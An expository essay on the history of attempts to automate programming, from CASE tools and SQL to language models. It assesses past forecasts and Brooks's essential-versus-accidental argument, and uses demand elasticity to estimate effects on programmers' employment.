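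Exceptions caused a lot of the trouble. Suppose a tool uses diagrams to generate a COBOL program that bills every customer monthly, and then one large customer negotiates quarterly bills. If the diagrams can't represent this exception, a programmer adds it to the generated code. The next time somebody changes a diagram and regenerates the program, the tool overwrites the addition. The team can prevent this by no longer regenerating the program, but then the diagrams go out of date and the team is back to maintaining COBOL.

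Companies also struggled to combine tools because each vendor stored diagrams in its own way. IBM announced a common framework called AD/Cycle in 1989 but abandoned it within a few years. The researcher Chris Kemerer reported in 1992 that, a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools were never used and only 5% were widely used. Some tools lasted. Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility, which drew on Martin's methods, still had users decades later. They changed the model and regenerated the code, as its designers had intended, but they depended on whichever company owned the generator.

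O'Brien's 1988 survey of four code generators concluded that such tools could ease the software shortage but would not end it or eliminate the need for programmers. By 1991 even Ed Yourdon, a famous pessimist about the profession, had stopped blaming tools. He predicted mass unemployment among American programmers in a book that year, but a later magazine article, *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, quotes him as saying that foreign competition, not users writing their own programs, would put them out of work.

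Executable models were meant to put everything into the diagram, so that nobody would need to edit the generated code. To describe a lift door, an engineer draws three states (open, closing and closed) and an arrow from "closing" back to "open" labelled "obstruction". A generator turns the drawing into C or Java code that reopens the door if something obstructs it while closing. From 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, promoted a related approach as Model Driven Architecture. An article from Unix News International, a trade publication, predicted that development would become "simply a matter of drawing lines on a screen", though it conceded that people had suggested this with each new generation of languages.

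The arrow shows when the door should reopen, but not how to calculate how long the door should then wait. Engineers had to write such calculations in an "action language" with conditions and loops, which is a programming language. Large diagrams were also awkward to share. Two programmers can change the same text file and combine their changes line by line, which is much harder with drawings. Executable models have done best in fields where engineers already design with diagrams, such as car electronics and the guidance algorithms for Orion.

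Low-code tools, which the research firm Forrester named in 2014, replaced diagrams with forms and settings. Someone who wants an app for requesting leave drags a date box and a button onto a screen, chooses a table to store the requests, and sets a rule that sends each one to the employee's manager. The vendor's system generates the app or runs it from these settings, and the person who made it may never see any source code.

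This works well when the company's rules resemble the ones the vendor expected. If staff on rotating shifts earn leave by a complicated formula, somebody has to write the formula, and often some JavaScript as well. Ready-made connectors link the app to popular products, but a programmer may need to write a new one for an old payroll system. Leaving the vendor is harder still, because other systems can't use the settings. When Google closed its low-code tool App Maker in January 2021, customers could keep their data but had to rebuild any apps they still needed, because they could not move them directly to another platform.

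### The knowledge that a short request leaves out

Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who studied automatic programming at MIT, argued in *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects* (1988) that nobody could build the system people imagined, which would take brief requests from end users, work in any field and produce the whole program without further help. They saw every practical tool as a compromise among these goals.

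Their reason was that a brief request makes sense only to somebody who knows the field. If a teacher asks a colleague for the class average, the colleague knows without being told to leave out a pupil who moved away in October. A computer given this request needs the same knowledge of schools, and one meant to work in any field also needs knowledge of banks, hospitals and shipping. If it never asks questions, it must correctly guess everything the request leaves open.

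Toolmakers therefore gave up one property or another. FOCUS and the General Mills generator accepted short requests because they handled only business data, so their makers could build in the usual assumptions. Very high-level programming languages worked in many fields, but only programmers could use them. Rich and Waters gave up full automation and designed the Programmer's Apprentice to assist a human programmer. It had a library of "clichés", their term for standard ways of doing common programming jobs. One cliché might be to go through a file, keep the records that meet a condition, and print a total for each group. The programmer named a cliché and said which file and condition to use, and the assistant wrote the code.

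The Programmer's Apprentice saved typing and prevented some slips, but researchers had to write every cliché, or standard programming pattern, by hand in a form the computer could manipulate. A programmer picks up a vast number of these over a career, along with facts about customers and machines that no one has written down. The Programmer's Apprentice remained a research prototype. Large language models have since learned many programming clichés from existing text, so this obstacle has largely gone. They still lack access to facts about customers and machines that nobody has written down or given them.

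### Programming that people don't call programming

The most successful tool for end users was the spreadsheet. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first one for personal computers, in 1979. In Microsoft Excel, a later spreadsheet, a teacher with thirty marks in a column can type `=AVERAGE(B2:B31)` to get the mean without writing a loop or compiling anything. Excel ignores empty cells and displays an error if there are no marks, so the formula nearly meets the specification in the earlier example. But if the teacher has typed a zero for each absent pupil, Excel includes those zeros in the mean.

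SQL, the standard language for questioning databases, has a similar origin. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce introduced it at IBM in 1974, under the name SEQUEL, and hoped that accountants, engineers and town planners would use it. A query for total sales per customer closely resembles the application generator's request:

```
SELECT CUSTOMER, SUM(UNITS)
FROM SALES
WHERE YEAR BETWEEN 1980 AND 1982
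GROUP BY CUSTOMER
```

Many analysts and scientists write SQL, but professional programmers became its main users and put queries like this one inside larger programs. SQL freed them from writing the search through the records, which the database system now plans. SQL has been an enormous success as a way of stating what you want instead of how to get it, but less successful as a way of doing without programmers.

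Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers estimated in 2005 that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, about 13 million would say they programmed at work, and fewer than 3 million would be professional programmers. These were projections, and not everyone who uses a spreadsheet writes formulas, but the gaps between the numbers are so large that professionals were almost certainly a small minority of the people who told computers how to calculate something.

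People who write spreadsheet formulas make the same kinds of mistakes as programmers, but they usually lack programmers' habits of testing and review. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the spreadsheet behind an influential economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked high public debt to slow growth. One formula that should have averaged figures for twenty countries left out the last five. The error had gone unnoticed for about three years while politicians cited the results, though it was not the paper's most consequential problem.

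Martin forecast that people outside the profession would create more and more applications, and they did so on a huge scale, though more with spreadsheets than with the mainframe languages he was recommending. Spreadsheets are evidence against the idea that people would stop writing code, because a formula is a small piece of code and millions of people who had never programmed began to write them. They are much weaker evidence about whether programmers were still needed. *EDP Analyzer* reported in 1981 that much of what users built for themselves was not on any backlog, because computing departments considered it too specialised or "too trivial" to bother with. A spreadsheet that did such a job took no work away from programmers, because they would not have done the job anyway.

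## How accurate were long-range forecasts about programming?

Martin, IBM and the makers of CASE tools promised results within a few years, and most of them had something to sell. Other writers, usually with no product to promote, described programming ten, twenty or a hundred years ahead. They mostly tried to predict what programmers would work with and who else would start programming, and few expected programmers to disappear.

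### Cheap computers and millions of programmers

In 1972 a programmer needed a very expensive computer, a staff to run it, and permission to use it. Butler Lampson (1972), of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argued in a *Guest Editorial* for *Software: Practice and Experience* that these requirements made programming more like designing aircraft than writing poetry. He expected cheap hardware to change this within about a decade.

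He predicted that engineers could probably build a machine roughly as powerful as the IBM 360/65, a large mainframe, within five years and certainly within ten. It would cost about $500 to manufacture in lots of 100,000. It would run ten million instructions a second and have 32 kilobytes of main memory, a megabyte of slower storage, a modem and a screen that could show a page of text.

Ten years later, in 1982, Commodore launched the Commodore 64 home computer for $595. It had twice the main memory Lampson wanted, but it ran at most half a million instructions a second and had no megabyte of fast storage. Around 1990, personal computers reached the speed he wanted, so he was about right on price but roughly eight years too optimistic about the speed it would buy.

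Lampson put no date on the consequences. Because it would cost so little to start, he thought, millions of people would write nontrivial programs, and hundreds of thousands would try to sell them. Almost everyone who used a pencil would use a computer, though most people would do no serious programming. All of this happened. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers's projection for the United States alone was well into the millions. Lampson also warned that it would remain difficult to write the many programs that have to work with larger systems through complicated, badly defined interfaces. People who build low-code apps still run into this when they try to connect one to an old payroll system.

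Lampson's most ambitious guess was that programmers would someday follow coding rules that let a machine verify their programs, without making the programs twice as long. Rust comes close for memory errors, but proving that a program meets a full specification remained far too laborious for everyday use. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic noted that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. It also announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. His guess may be starting to come true after 54 years because AI systems can write proofs, a development he did not foresee.

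### Components and specifications

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in "Beyond Programming Languages" (1979) that the languages of the time would be inadequate for the systems people wanted to build. He thought programmers spent most of their effort combining, changing and explaining existing programs, while languages were designed for writing new algorithms. He wanted higher-level systems in which programmers would describe ready-made packages and their properties instead of spelling out each step.

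Winograd described programmers' work accurately. The computing departments that spent 70% of their programming effort on maintenance in 1983 fit his account, and a web developer today may write a few hundred lines that depend on hundreds of packages written by other people. But programmers still combine those packages by writing code in programming languages, so the replacement he hoped for has not arrived. We can't judge his timing, because he was proposing research and gave no deadline.

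In *The future of programming*, Wasserman and Gutz (1982) expected better tools over the next five years: programming environments whose parts worked together, debuggers that showed source code instead of machine code, and quick ways to build prototypes. Much of this arrived on time. In 1983, Borland's Turbo Pascal combined an editor and a compiler in one $50 program, and debuggers that stepped through source code reached personal computers a few years later.

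Wasserman and Gutz expected that between the mid-1980s and 2000, companies would buy cheap packaged software for small computers instead of employing specialists to write their own. They also expected programmers to have personal machines and to assemble systems from well-specified, well-documented components. The packages and personal machines arrived by 2000. Components took longer because programmers needed an easy way to publish, find and update them, which the internet provided. The largest collection, npm, for JavaScript, started in 2010. The quality of components has also been uneven. In 2016 a developer withdrew an 11-line package from npm, and thousands of projects that depended on it stopped building, including many whose owners had never heard of it.

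They expected programmers in the early 21st century to describe the functions they wanted, perhaps in a formal specification language or as a set of rules, and to get a program back. They admitted this was speculative. In the example of the teacher's marks, somebody would write the specification in mathematical notation, and a tool would derive the code from it.

In the 2020s people began to create programs from descriptions on a large scale, but they wrote the descriptions in English and gave them to large language models. A formal specification has to define what happens when the class is empty, while an English one can leave it open, which is partly why Böckeler got different code from the same text. Wasserman and Gutz were right in 1982 that people would create programs from descriptions, but a company that believed them and trained its programmers in formal specification would have prepared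 them to write the wrong kind of description.

The forecasters were surprisingly cautious about how soon ordinary users would take up programming. They expected this to become very common in the early 21st century, and saw database query languages as its forerunners. VisiCalc had already been on sale for three years, and spreadsheets made programming by ordinary users very common well before the date they predicted.

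### A hundred years of recognisable programs

Graham (2003), a programmer and essayist, looked furthest ahead. In "The Hundred-Year Language", he guessed that people in a century would still tell computers what to do using programs we would recognise as such. He set aside the possibility that people would simply tell computers what they wanted, because little progress had been made on it. His main reason was that programming languages are notations, and he expected them to change slowly, as mathematical notation does.

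The forecast runs until 2103, so nobody can score it yet. A programmer from 2003 could read most of the code that people and AI systems write in 2026, and Python, which Graham mentioned as a promising new language, is now among the most popular. This supports his argument about notation. His argument from slow progress did much worse, because within twenty years language models were turning English requests into working programs. Notation could stay much the same despite this progress because the models write their programs in the old notation.

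Graham also guessed, wrongly, that Java would be an evolutionary dead end, a popular language without descendants, as he thought COBOL had been. In *Hundred Year Language* (Logan, 2003), a forum discussion of the essay, one member objected within a day that Java had already evolved into several new languages, including Microsoft's C#. Kotlin, which many programmers now use for Android apps, is a later descendant.

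Graham expected programmers to waste nearly all of the extra speed from new hardware, and to ignore most opportunities for parallel computing, in which many processors work at once, except in special applications. This is still true of most everyday programs. But training a large language model is a special application that uses thousands of processors at once, and it produced the ability that Graham had set aside. His list of problems that could use unlimited computing power included image rendering, cryptography and simulation, but not machine learning.

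### Why the ideas of the 1960s did not replace text files

Graham was content for programming to change slowly, but the interface designer Bret Victor thought it was a failure. Victor (2013), in *The Future of Programming*, gave a talk as if it were 1973 and he were predicting programming forty years ahead from the best recent research. He picked out four ideas:

- People could program by working directly on data. In Sketchpad, which Ivan Sutherland built in 1962, a user drew a sloppy shape and marked which lines had to be perpendicular. The computer turned it into a rectangle, and kept it rectangular when the user dragged a corner.
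- People could state goals instead of procedures. The language Prolog let a programmer describe a result and have the computer search for a way to reach it.
- People could arrange programs in space instead of as lines of text. GRAIL, a system from the RAND Corporation, recognised boxes and arrows that a programmer drew on a tablet, and treated them as a flow chart.
- Programs could run on many processors at once instead of following a single list of instructions.

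He used these ideas to make forecasts for 2013 that his audience of programmers knew to be false. He predicted that nobody would write code in text files or create web documents with markup languages. Nobody would write programs to suit another program's fixed interface, because programs would negotiate a common language themselves. Victor was joking, so these forecasts can't count against him, but they fairly represent what an enthusiast in 1973 might have predicted.

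Victor blamed people's reluctance to unlearn what they knew. He said programmers who wrote in binary saw no value in assembly language, and assembly programmers later saw none in Fortran. But Fortran is a poor example, because programmers adopted it quickly once they saw that it produced fast programs and saved money.

This suggests that practical obstacles, as well as stubbornness, held back Victor's four ideas. Text, for example, works in any editor and is easier for a team to share than drawings. People did adopt the ideas where they were useful. SQL lets people program with goals, and spreadsheets let them work directly on data. Coding agents have made some progress towards programs that negotiate, because an agent can read the documentation of an unfamiliar service and write the code to use it, though that code still relies on a fixed interface.

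The online magazine De Programmatica Ipsum later agreed with Victor that programmers were still writing procedures in text files. It also predicted that GitHub Copilot, which uses a language model to suggest code, would not change the experience of programming much in the long run. Coding agents still write procedures in text files, but the prediction about Copilot looked wrong within a few years, when many programmers began to spend their days giving instructions to agents and checking the results.

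### Would machines write most of their own code by 2040?

In 2017, Billings, McCaskey and two colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made the boldest forecast with a specific date. They predicted in *Will humans even write code in 2040* that machines would write most of their own code by 2040.

Billings and colleagues began with a researcher who asks a colleague how hot a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes, "under standard assumptions". The colleague has to work out what those assumptions are, recognise that the heat equation applies (or find enough measurements to estimate from), and write a program. Billings and colleagues asked whether the colleague had to be human. This was a good test because it required not just typing but also the knowledge whose absence had defeated earlier attempts at automatic programming.

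Their evidence was a list of technologies that already existed:

- DeepCoder and AutoML, which used machine learning to produce programs
- Eclipse tools that generated data structures and user interfaces from models
- editors that completed or recommended code
- scientific libraries with increasingly standard interfaces

They also saw a growing need, because scientific computers were combining more and more kinds of processor, a trend they called "extreme heterogeneity", and people found it hard to write efficient programs for all of them.

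The forecast is vague about what counts as machine-written code. Billings and colleagues include the Eclipse generators, so ordinary rule-following tools qualify. The Orion team's tools were already writing code for its guidance algorithms by that standard in 2012, and if compilers count too, machines were writing much of their own code in the 1950s. The forecast is only interesting if it means source code that people would otherwise have written.

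On that reading, the forecast came true early at the leading AI companies, at least. AI systems were writing most of the code there by late 2026, nine years into a 23-year forecast. The share across all the world's software is lower and much harder to measure. If the rest of the industry follows reasonably quickly, Billings and colleagues will have been too cautious by years, although many readers in 2017 probably thought their forecast was far too bold.

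Most specialists at the time had good reasons to expect slow progress. Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues explained in *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) that most systems treated writing a program as a search through possible programs for one that met the requirements. If each line could be any of ten things, there would be 1,000 possible three-line programs and a trillion possible twelve-line ones. Researchers could rule out many candidates at once, but still found it hard to produce programs longer than about a dozen lines. One system, DeepCoder, used a neural network to predict which building blocks a program would need, so that an ordinary search had fewer combinations to try.

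Search worked well for narrow jobs. In Microsoft Excel, if someone types the first person's initials beside a column of full names, a feature called Flash Fill finds a small program that fills in the rest. Gottschlich and colleagues considered university-level programming contest problems an open challenge. They also thought that most of the tutorials and textbooks people learn from were unsuitable for data-hungry methods such as deep learning, and that progress might require new methods that could learn from such material.

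Language models turned out to be such a method. A model trained on huge amounts of code and writing about code can produce a plausible program without enumerating the possibilities, and a coding agent can then test and repair it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in "OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest" (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's ICPC, while the best human team solved 11.

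Billings and colleagues correctly expected machine learning and natural language processing to matter, but none of the products they listed became the main way to automate programming. They also speculated that machines would develop "native" languages more efficient than ours, but coding agents still write Python, Rust and other languages that people designed, partly because they learned from code that people wrote.

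Their best argument was that "adoption will be quick" because scientists wouldn't have to learn a new language or install its tools to use generated code. Those requirements had largely kept other new ways of programming scientific computers, such as the language Chapel, from changing the field. The prediction was right, and the reasoning behind it also explains a difference from CASE tools. A team that tries a coding agent can describe the task in English and get back ordinary source code, which works with the compiler, tests and review methods the team already has. If the team dislikes the agent, it can keep the code and stop using the agent.

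The same researchers were too pessimistic about machine-generated code but too optimistic about self-driving cars. They wrote in passing that by 2040 machine-generated code might be as common as self-driving cars would be "in the next couple of years", but by 2019 hardly anyone could ride in a self-driving car.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports forecasts as probabilities, which makes them easier to score. They asked 36 respondents when an AI system could write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. A task counted as feasible if one of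 the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year of choosing to. The combined forecast gave this an even chance within 8.2 years, or by the second half of 2024.

In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, could write simple Python functions from descriptions. Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 of the survey's short-term milestones, judged that AI had met this one by February 2023. The forecast date was therefore one and a half to three years too late, depending on which date you accept for the milestone.

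The question can also be read more strictly, as asking whether a system could work out the algorithm from a specification and a few examples. Codex had seen quicksort many times during training, so its ability to write the algorithm doesn't prove that it could do this. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same question to researchers in October 2023, when ChatGPT had been writing such programs for almost a year. The date with even odds was still in the future, at about 2025, compared with about 2027 in a 2022 survey. Either many respondents read the question strictly or they had not kept up with what existing systems could do.

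The 2023 survey also included harder programming tasks. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website from scratch that takes payments securely, given only a set of specifications. Services such as Lovable and Replit were already selling something close to this in 2025, although security researchers found serious holes in some of the sites built with them. Respondents also gave at least even odds that by 2033 AI could find and fix a security flaw in a widely used open-source project. Automated systems found and patched real flaws in such projects in August 2025, at the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

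Early successes are a biased sample, so these results don't show that experts always expect AI too late. Milestones met early can be scored before those that are running late. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that AI had met two of the 2016 milestones, at poker and Atari games, both early and the Atari one by about 13 years. But the 2016 respondents had expected AI to meet about four milestones by the start of 2022, so they were slightly too optimistic overall, though the difference could be due to chance. Scorers also disagree about the Atari milestone, which Levermore did not accept as met even by 2023.

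Across all 32 milestones, Levermore found no overall bias toward predicting them too early or too late. The researchers had expected about nine to be met, and he counted ten. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). They scored 0.21. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

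Their forecast for Python code scored far worse than that average. In the version of the question Levermore used, respondents gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten. He scored the forecasts after five and a half years and rounded the probability down to 10%, so this one scored (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. Rounding down was harsh, but drawing a straight line between the two points gives about 24% and a score of 0.57, which is still poor. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than researchers expected at coding and writing text, and slower at games and robotics.

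The researchers expected the automation of whole occupations to take much longer. In 2023 their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that they could do the same for every occupation by 2116. These should be nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other heading. That heading covers programmers as well as mathematicians and AI researchers, so it's unclear how many respondents had programmers in mind. Researchers who predicted that AI would soon do particular coding tasks were evidently not always predicting that programmers would soon be unnecessary.

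### Direction, mechanism and timing

The table separates three parts of each forecast: which way things would change, what would cause the change, and when.

| Forecast | Horizon | Direction | Mechanism | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lampson, 1972 | 5 to 10 years for hardware, none for the rest | Right: millions more people programmed | Right: cheap computers | Hardware speed about 8 years too early |
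| Winograd, 1979 | None | Right: most work is on existing programs | Mostly wrong: languages survived | No date to score |
| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | 5 years to the early 21st century | Right: packages, components, programs from descriptions | Wrong on formal specifications | Tools on time, components too early |
| Graham, 2003 | 100 years | Right so far on notation, wrong on Java | Notation does change slowly | Still open |
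| Victor's mock forecasts "from 1973" | 40 years | Mostly wrong: text files remained | Useful mainly in databases, spreadsheets and similar niches | Missed |
| Billings and colleagues, 2017 | 23 years | Right | Partly right: machine learning, but by another route | About 14 years too late for leading AI companies |
| 2016 survey, simple Python code | 8.2 years | Right | Not asked | 1.5 to 3 years too late |

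Forecasters tended to expect a change too early when it depended on many people building or agreeing on something, such as a stock of good components or a replacement for text files. The recent forecasts about machines writing code gave dates that were too late. This pattern is only suggestive, because the collection is small, comes from well-informed people, and leaves out any foolish forecasts that nobody preserved.

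The direction of change was the easiest thing to forecast, so getting it right deserves the least credit. By the 1970s, compilers had already moved programming to a higher level and brought new people into it, and a forecaster could be right by predicting that this would continue.

Forecasters had the most trouble predicting how machines would write code, and mistakes about this caused some of their mistakes about timing. Gottschlich and colleagues were right that searching through possible programs becomes unmanageable as programs grow. Someone who assumed in 2018 that machines would have to write code this way could reasonably conclude that large programs were decades away. Language models got around the problem by learning from code that programmers had already written.

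## What changes, and what stays, when programming moves to a higher level?

In 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for its planned missile defence system. He then published eight essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explaining why he thought nobody could make that software trustworthy. One of them contains the remark mentioned earlier that "automatic programming" had always just meant using a higher-level language.

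His oldest example was a 1940s paper in which Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible and concluded that it was. At the time, programmers punched holes in paper tape themselves. With Gorn's system, a programmer would type a code such as CLA and the computer would punch the right holes. Today we call this an assembler, and we consider using one to be unusually laborious programming. People later applied the term "automatic programming" to Fortran compilers, and eventually stopped using it for those too.

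A forecast that computers will take over programming can therefore come true several times without programming ending. Each time, the computer takes over the work that was called programming, and people start using the word for whatever they still have to write.

### Deciding what to say and saying it

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, tried to explain what survives each of these changes. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into "essence" and "accidents", terms taken from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in the problem. Accidental difficulties, in the sense of incidental ones, come from having to express the solution in a form that a computer can run. In the example of the teacher's marks, deciding how to treat absent pupils is essential, while writing a loop and finding a place in the processor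 for the running total are accidental.

Brooks thought that four properties made software inherently hard:

- Complexity: a large program has many different parts that affect one another, because programmers turn any repeated part into a single shared one.
- Conformity: a program has to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often for no good reason. A payroll program must follow the tax code however untidy it is.
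- Changeability: people find new uses for successful software, and it usually outlives the machine it was written for.
- Invisibility: software has no natural shape in space, so no single drawing can show all of it, as a floor plan can show a building.

Brooks argued that the most successful past advances had all dealt with accidental difficulties, and that each had a natural limit. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, gave programmers answers while they still remembered the question, but people can't notice improvements in response time below about a tenth of a second. High-level languages removed the details of the machine, but at most they could supply every concept the programmer already had in mind. After that, he wrote, the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

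### How much a faster tool can save

Brooks's argument rests on a calculation that works for any tool. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share *c* of the work *g* times faster. That share now takes c/g, the rest still takes 1 − c, and the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c) + c/g)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about parallel computers in 1967. If a programmer spends half of a 100-hour project writing code, and a tool makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 hours instead of 50. The whole project then takes 55 hours instead of 100, so it is only 1.8 times faster.

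To make the whole job ten times faster, the tool has to cut 100 hours to 10. That is impossible if it leaves more than 10 of those hours unchanged, even if everything else becomes instant. So *c*, the share of the work the tool speeds up, must be at least 90%, and higher if the tool takes any time. A tool that does its share 100 times faster must cover about 91% of the work, and one that does it ten times faster must cover all of it.

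The table applies the formula to several estimates of how much work consists of expressing a program and correcting the result.

| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Tool is 5 times faster | Tool is 10 times faster | Tool is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% (Hopper, 1955) | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 50% (Brooks's upper estimate, 1995) | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 67% (IBM's budget before the final run, 1954) | 2.14 | 2.5 | 3 |
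| 90% (the threshold for a tenfold gain) | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. By the same formula, a fivefold gain on the whole job is possible only if at least 80% of the work was accidental, which is more than IBM's own sales estimate. He cited no measurements, and General Motors' programming and debugging costs fell only 2.5-fold with Fortran, so the fivefold figure probably applies to writing programs, not the whole job.

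In 1986 Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), he guessed that the accidental part of the work was "about half or less". He said measurement could settle the question, and noted that none of his many critics had put the share as high as nine-tenths.

Brooks's prediction that no single tool would bring a tenfold gain seems to have held, though he admitted that productivity figures were hard to find and compare. Ed Yourdon told him that some people were getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools together. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, had not seen any organisation improve tenfold, even with every new technique combined. His experience suggests that the 1986 paper was too optimistic in forecasting that a disciplined effort to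 combine the innovations under way should produce a tenfold gain.

### The work that nobody tried to do

The software engineer Dan Luu made a better objection than most of those Brooks answered in 1995. He pointed out in *Against essential and accidental complexity* that the calculation only covers jobs people already do. Some jobs involve so much accidental difficulty that nobody attempts them, so a survey of how programmers spend their time will miss them.

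One of Luu's examples was a query on data about how efficiently a company's software was running. The query drew on a store of about 100 petabytes and used roughly a year of processor time, but finished in minutes because it ran on many machines at once. In 1986, just collecting this data would have seemed absurd. Luu estimated that even in 2020, less than 1% of the complexity of such a task was essential, because almost all the effort went into coping with the tools.

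Another example was Windows 2000. About 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers worked on it, but their system for combining changes was so awkward that the whole team could merge at most about 100 a day. Luu thought better version control, better testing and faster machines could have made such a project ten times faster. Brooks had paid little attention to version control and had expected only marginal gains from faster machines.

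Luu's examples are good evidence against the idea that programmers in 1986 had at most a twofold gain left to find. They are much weaker evidence against Brooks's forecast, which was about one development in one decade, while Luu's gains came from many tools over more than thirty years. Brooks had also written in 1995 that a tenfold gain over forty years would be "hardly magical". But Luu does show that *c* depends on which jobs people choose to do, and that better tools change that choice.

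Brad Cox, who created the programming language Objective-C, criticized Brooks on different grounds. *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?* compares programmers to the gunsmiths of colonial America, who made every screw by hand. Interchangeable parts changed gunmaking, and Cox expected a market in ready-made software components to change programming in the same way. He called this a cultural change, not a technology. Brooks agreed enthusiastically about components, because reusing one avoids the work of designing it as well as writing it. Programmers did come to build software mostly from components, but they share most of them for free instead of buying them in the kind of market Cox imagined.

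### Why old layers stay in use

A new layer of abstraction means fewer people work on the layer below, but it seldom removes that layer. A Python program still runs as machine code. The Python interpreter, the program that carries out Python statements, is written mainly in C, and some people have to maintain it.

Programmers also still work at the lower levels when speed matters. Adding up a large table in C gives the same total whether the program goes along the rows or down the columns, but going down the columns can take several times as long. This is because C stores each row together, and the processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together. The C language doesn't define how the processor fetches memory, so a programmer has to look below the language to find out why the program is slow. In a few cases, people still write assembly language by hand. The widely used video decoder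 dav1d contains more assembly language than C because it repeats a few small calculations an enormous number of times.

Some work with hardware can't be done in a higher-level language. For example, when an operating system switches from one program to another, it has to save the contents of certain registers, which are storage locations inside the processor. Standard C has no names for these registers, so operating systems include a little assembly language to save them.

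The biggest reason is that old programs still work. A bank can rewrite millions of lines of COBOL in a newer language, but the work is very expensive, and customers will notice a difference only if something goes wrong. The translation of Bun suggests that AI may weaken this reason considerably, although most old business systems lack a test suite as thorough as Bun's.

New languages also take a long time to spread. In a 1980 survey of research on programming languages, William Wulf, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that languages took a very long time to get from invention to acceptance. He added that most people still programmed in old languages, so the research had not yet had much effect on the difficulty of programming. Adoption has remained slow. By about 1960, Lisp had automatic memory management, which frees programmers from saying when the computer can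 reuse a piece of memory. This feature became normal in commercial programming only after Java appeared in 1995. Rust began as a personal project in 2006, and the Linux kernel first accepted Rust code in 2022.

The delay is partly stubbornness, but a language is also much more useful once it has libraries, experienced programmers and answers to common questions. It gets those only when people use it, so a company that adopts it early has to do without them.

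Wulf also expected future improvements to produce solutions to more complex problems rather than cheaper solutions to the same ones. General Motors' Fortran programs had already followed this pattern, and so did Luu's queries. This matters for employment because programmers who become faster may take on more work.

### When faster programmers means more programmers

Whether a productivity gain creates or destroys programming jobs depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by about 1.5%.

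Suppose programmers become *g* times more productive and the price of software falls in step, to 1/g of its old level. If *e* is the same at every price, people buy g^e times as much software. Each piece takes 1/g as much labour, so the total amount of labour changes by a factor of

g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

If programmers become four times as productive and *e* is 1.5, people buy eight times as much software, which takes twice as many programmers to produce. If *e* is 0.5, people buy only twice as much, which takes half as many programmers. If *e* is 1, employment stays the same. Tim O'Reilly's two scenarios for a tenfold gain amount to assuming that *e* is about 1.3 or about 0.7.

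Nobody has a reliable estimate of *e* for software as a whole, but Brooks gave an example of how price can affect demand. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could justify another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted the company's existing procedures. In the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 computer could not, and changed the procedures to fit a ready-made package. Many buyers may have given up on custom software because of its price, and cheaper programming could bring them back.

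The formula assumes that software always needs people. Suppose AI does 99% of the work at no cost and people do the remaining 1%. Labour is then 100 times more productive, and with *e* at 1.5 the formula predicts ten times as many programmers. If AI can then do the last 1% too, no programmers are needed, however much software people want, and spending on the extra software goes to computing instead of wages.

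The formula can mislead well before that point, because AI isn't free. Say a program used to need $100 of labour and now needs $1 of labour and $5 of computing. Its price falls about 17-fold, not 100-fold, so with *e* still at 1.5 people buy about 68 times as much software. Each program needs a hundredth of the labour it used to, so employment falls by about a third instead of rising tenfold. The value of *e* is also unlikely to stay at 1.5 through such a large fall in price, since people have limited time to use new software.

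### Programmers' jobs since 2000

Between 2000 and 2024, the combined number of computer programmers and software developers in the US grew by about half, much faster than US employment as a whole, even though the number of programmers fell by about four-fifths. In 2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 530,000 programmers and about 640,000 software engineers, its name at the time for software developers. Its May 2024 survey found 109,870 programmers and 1,654,440 software developers.

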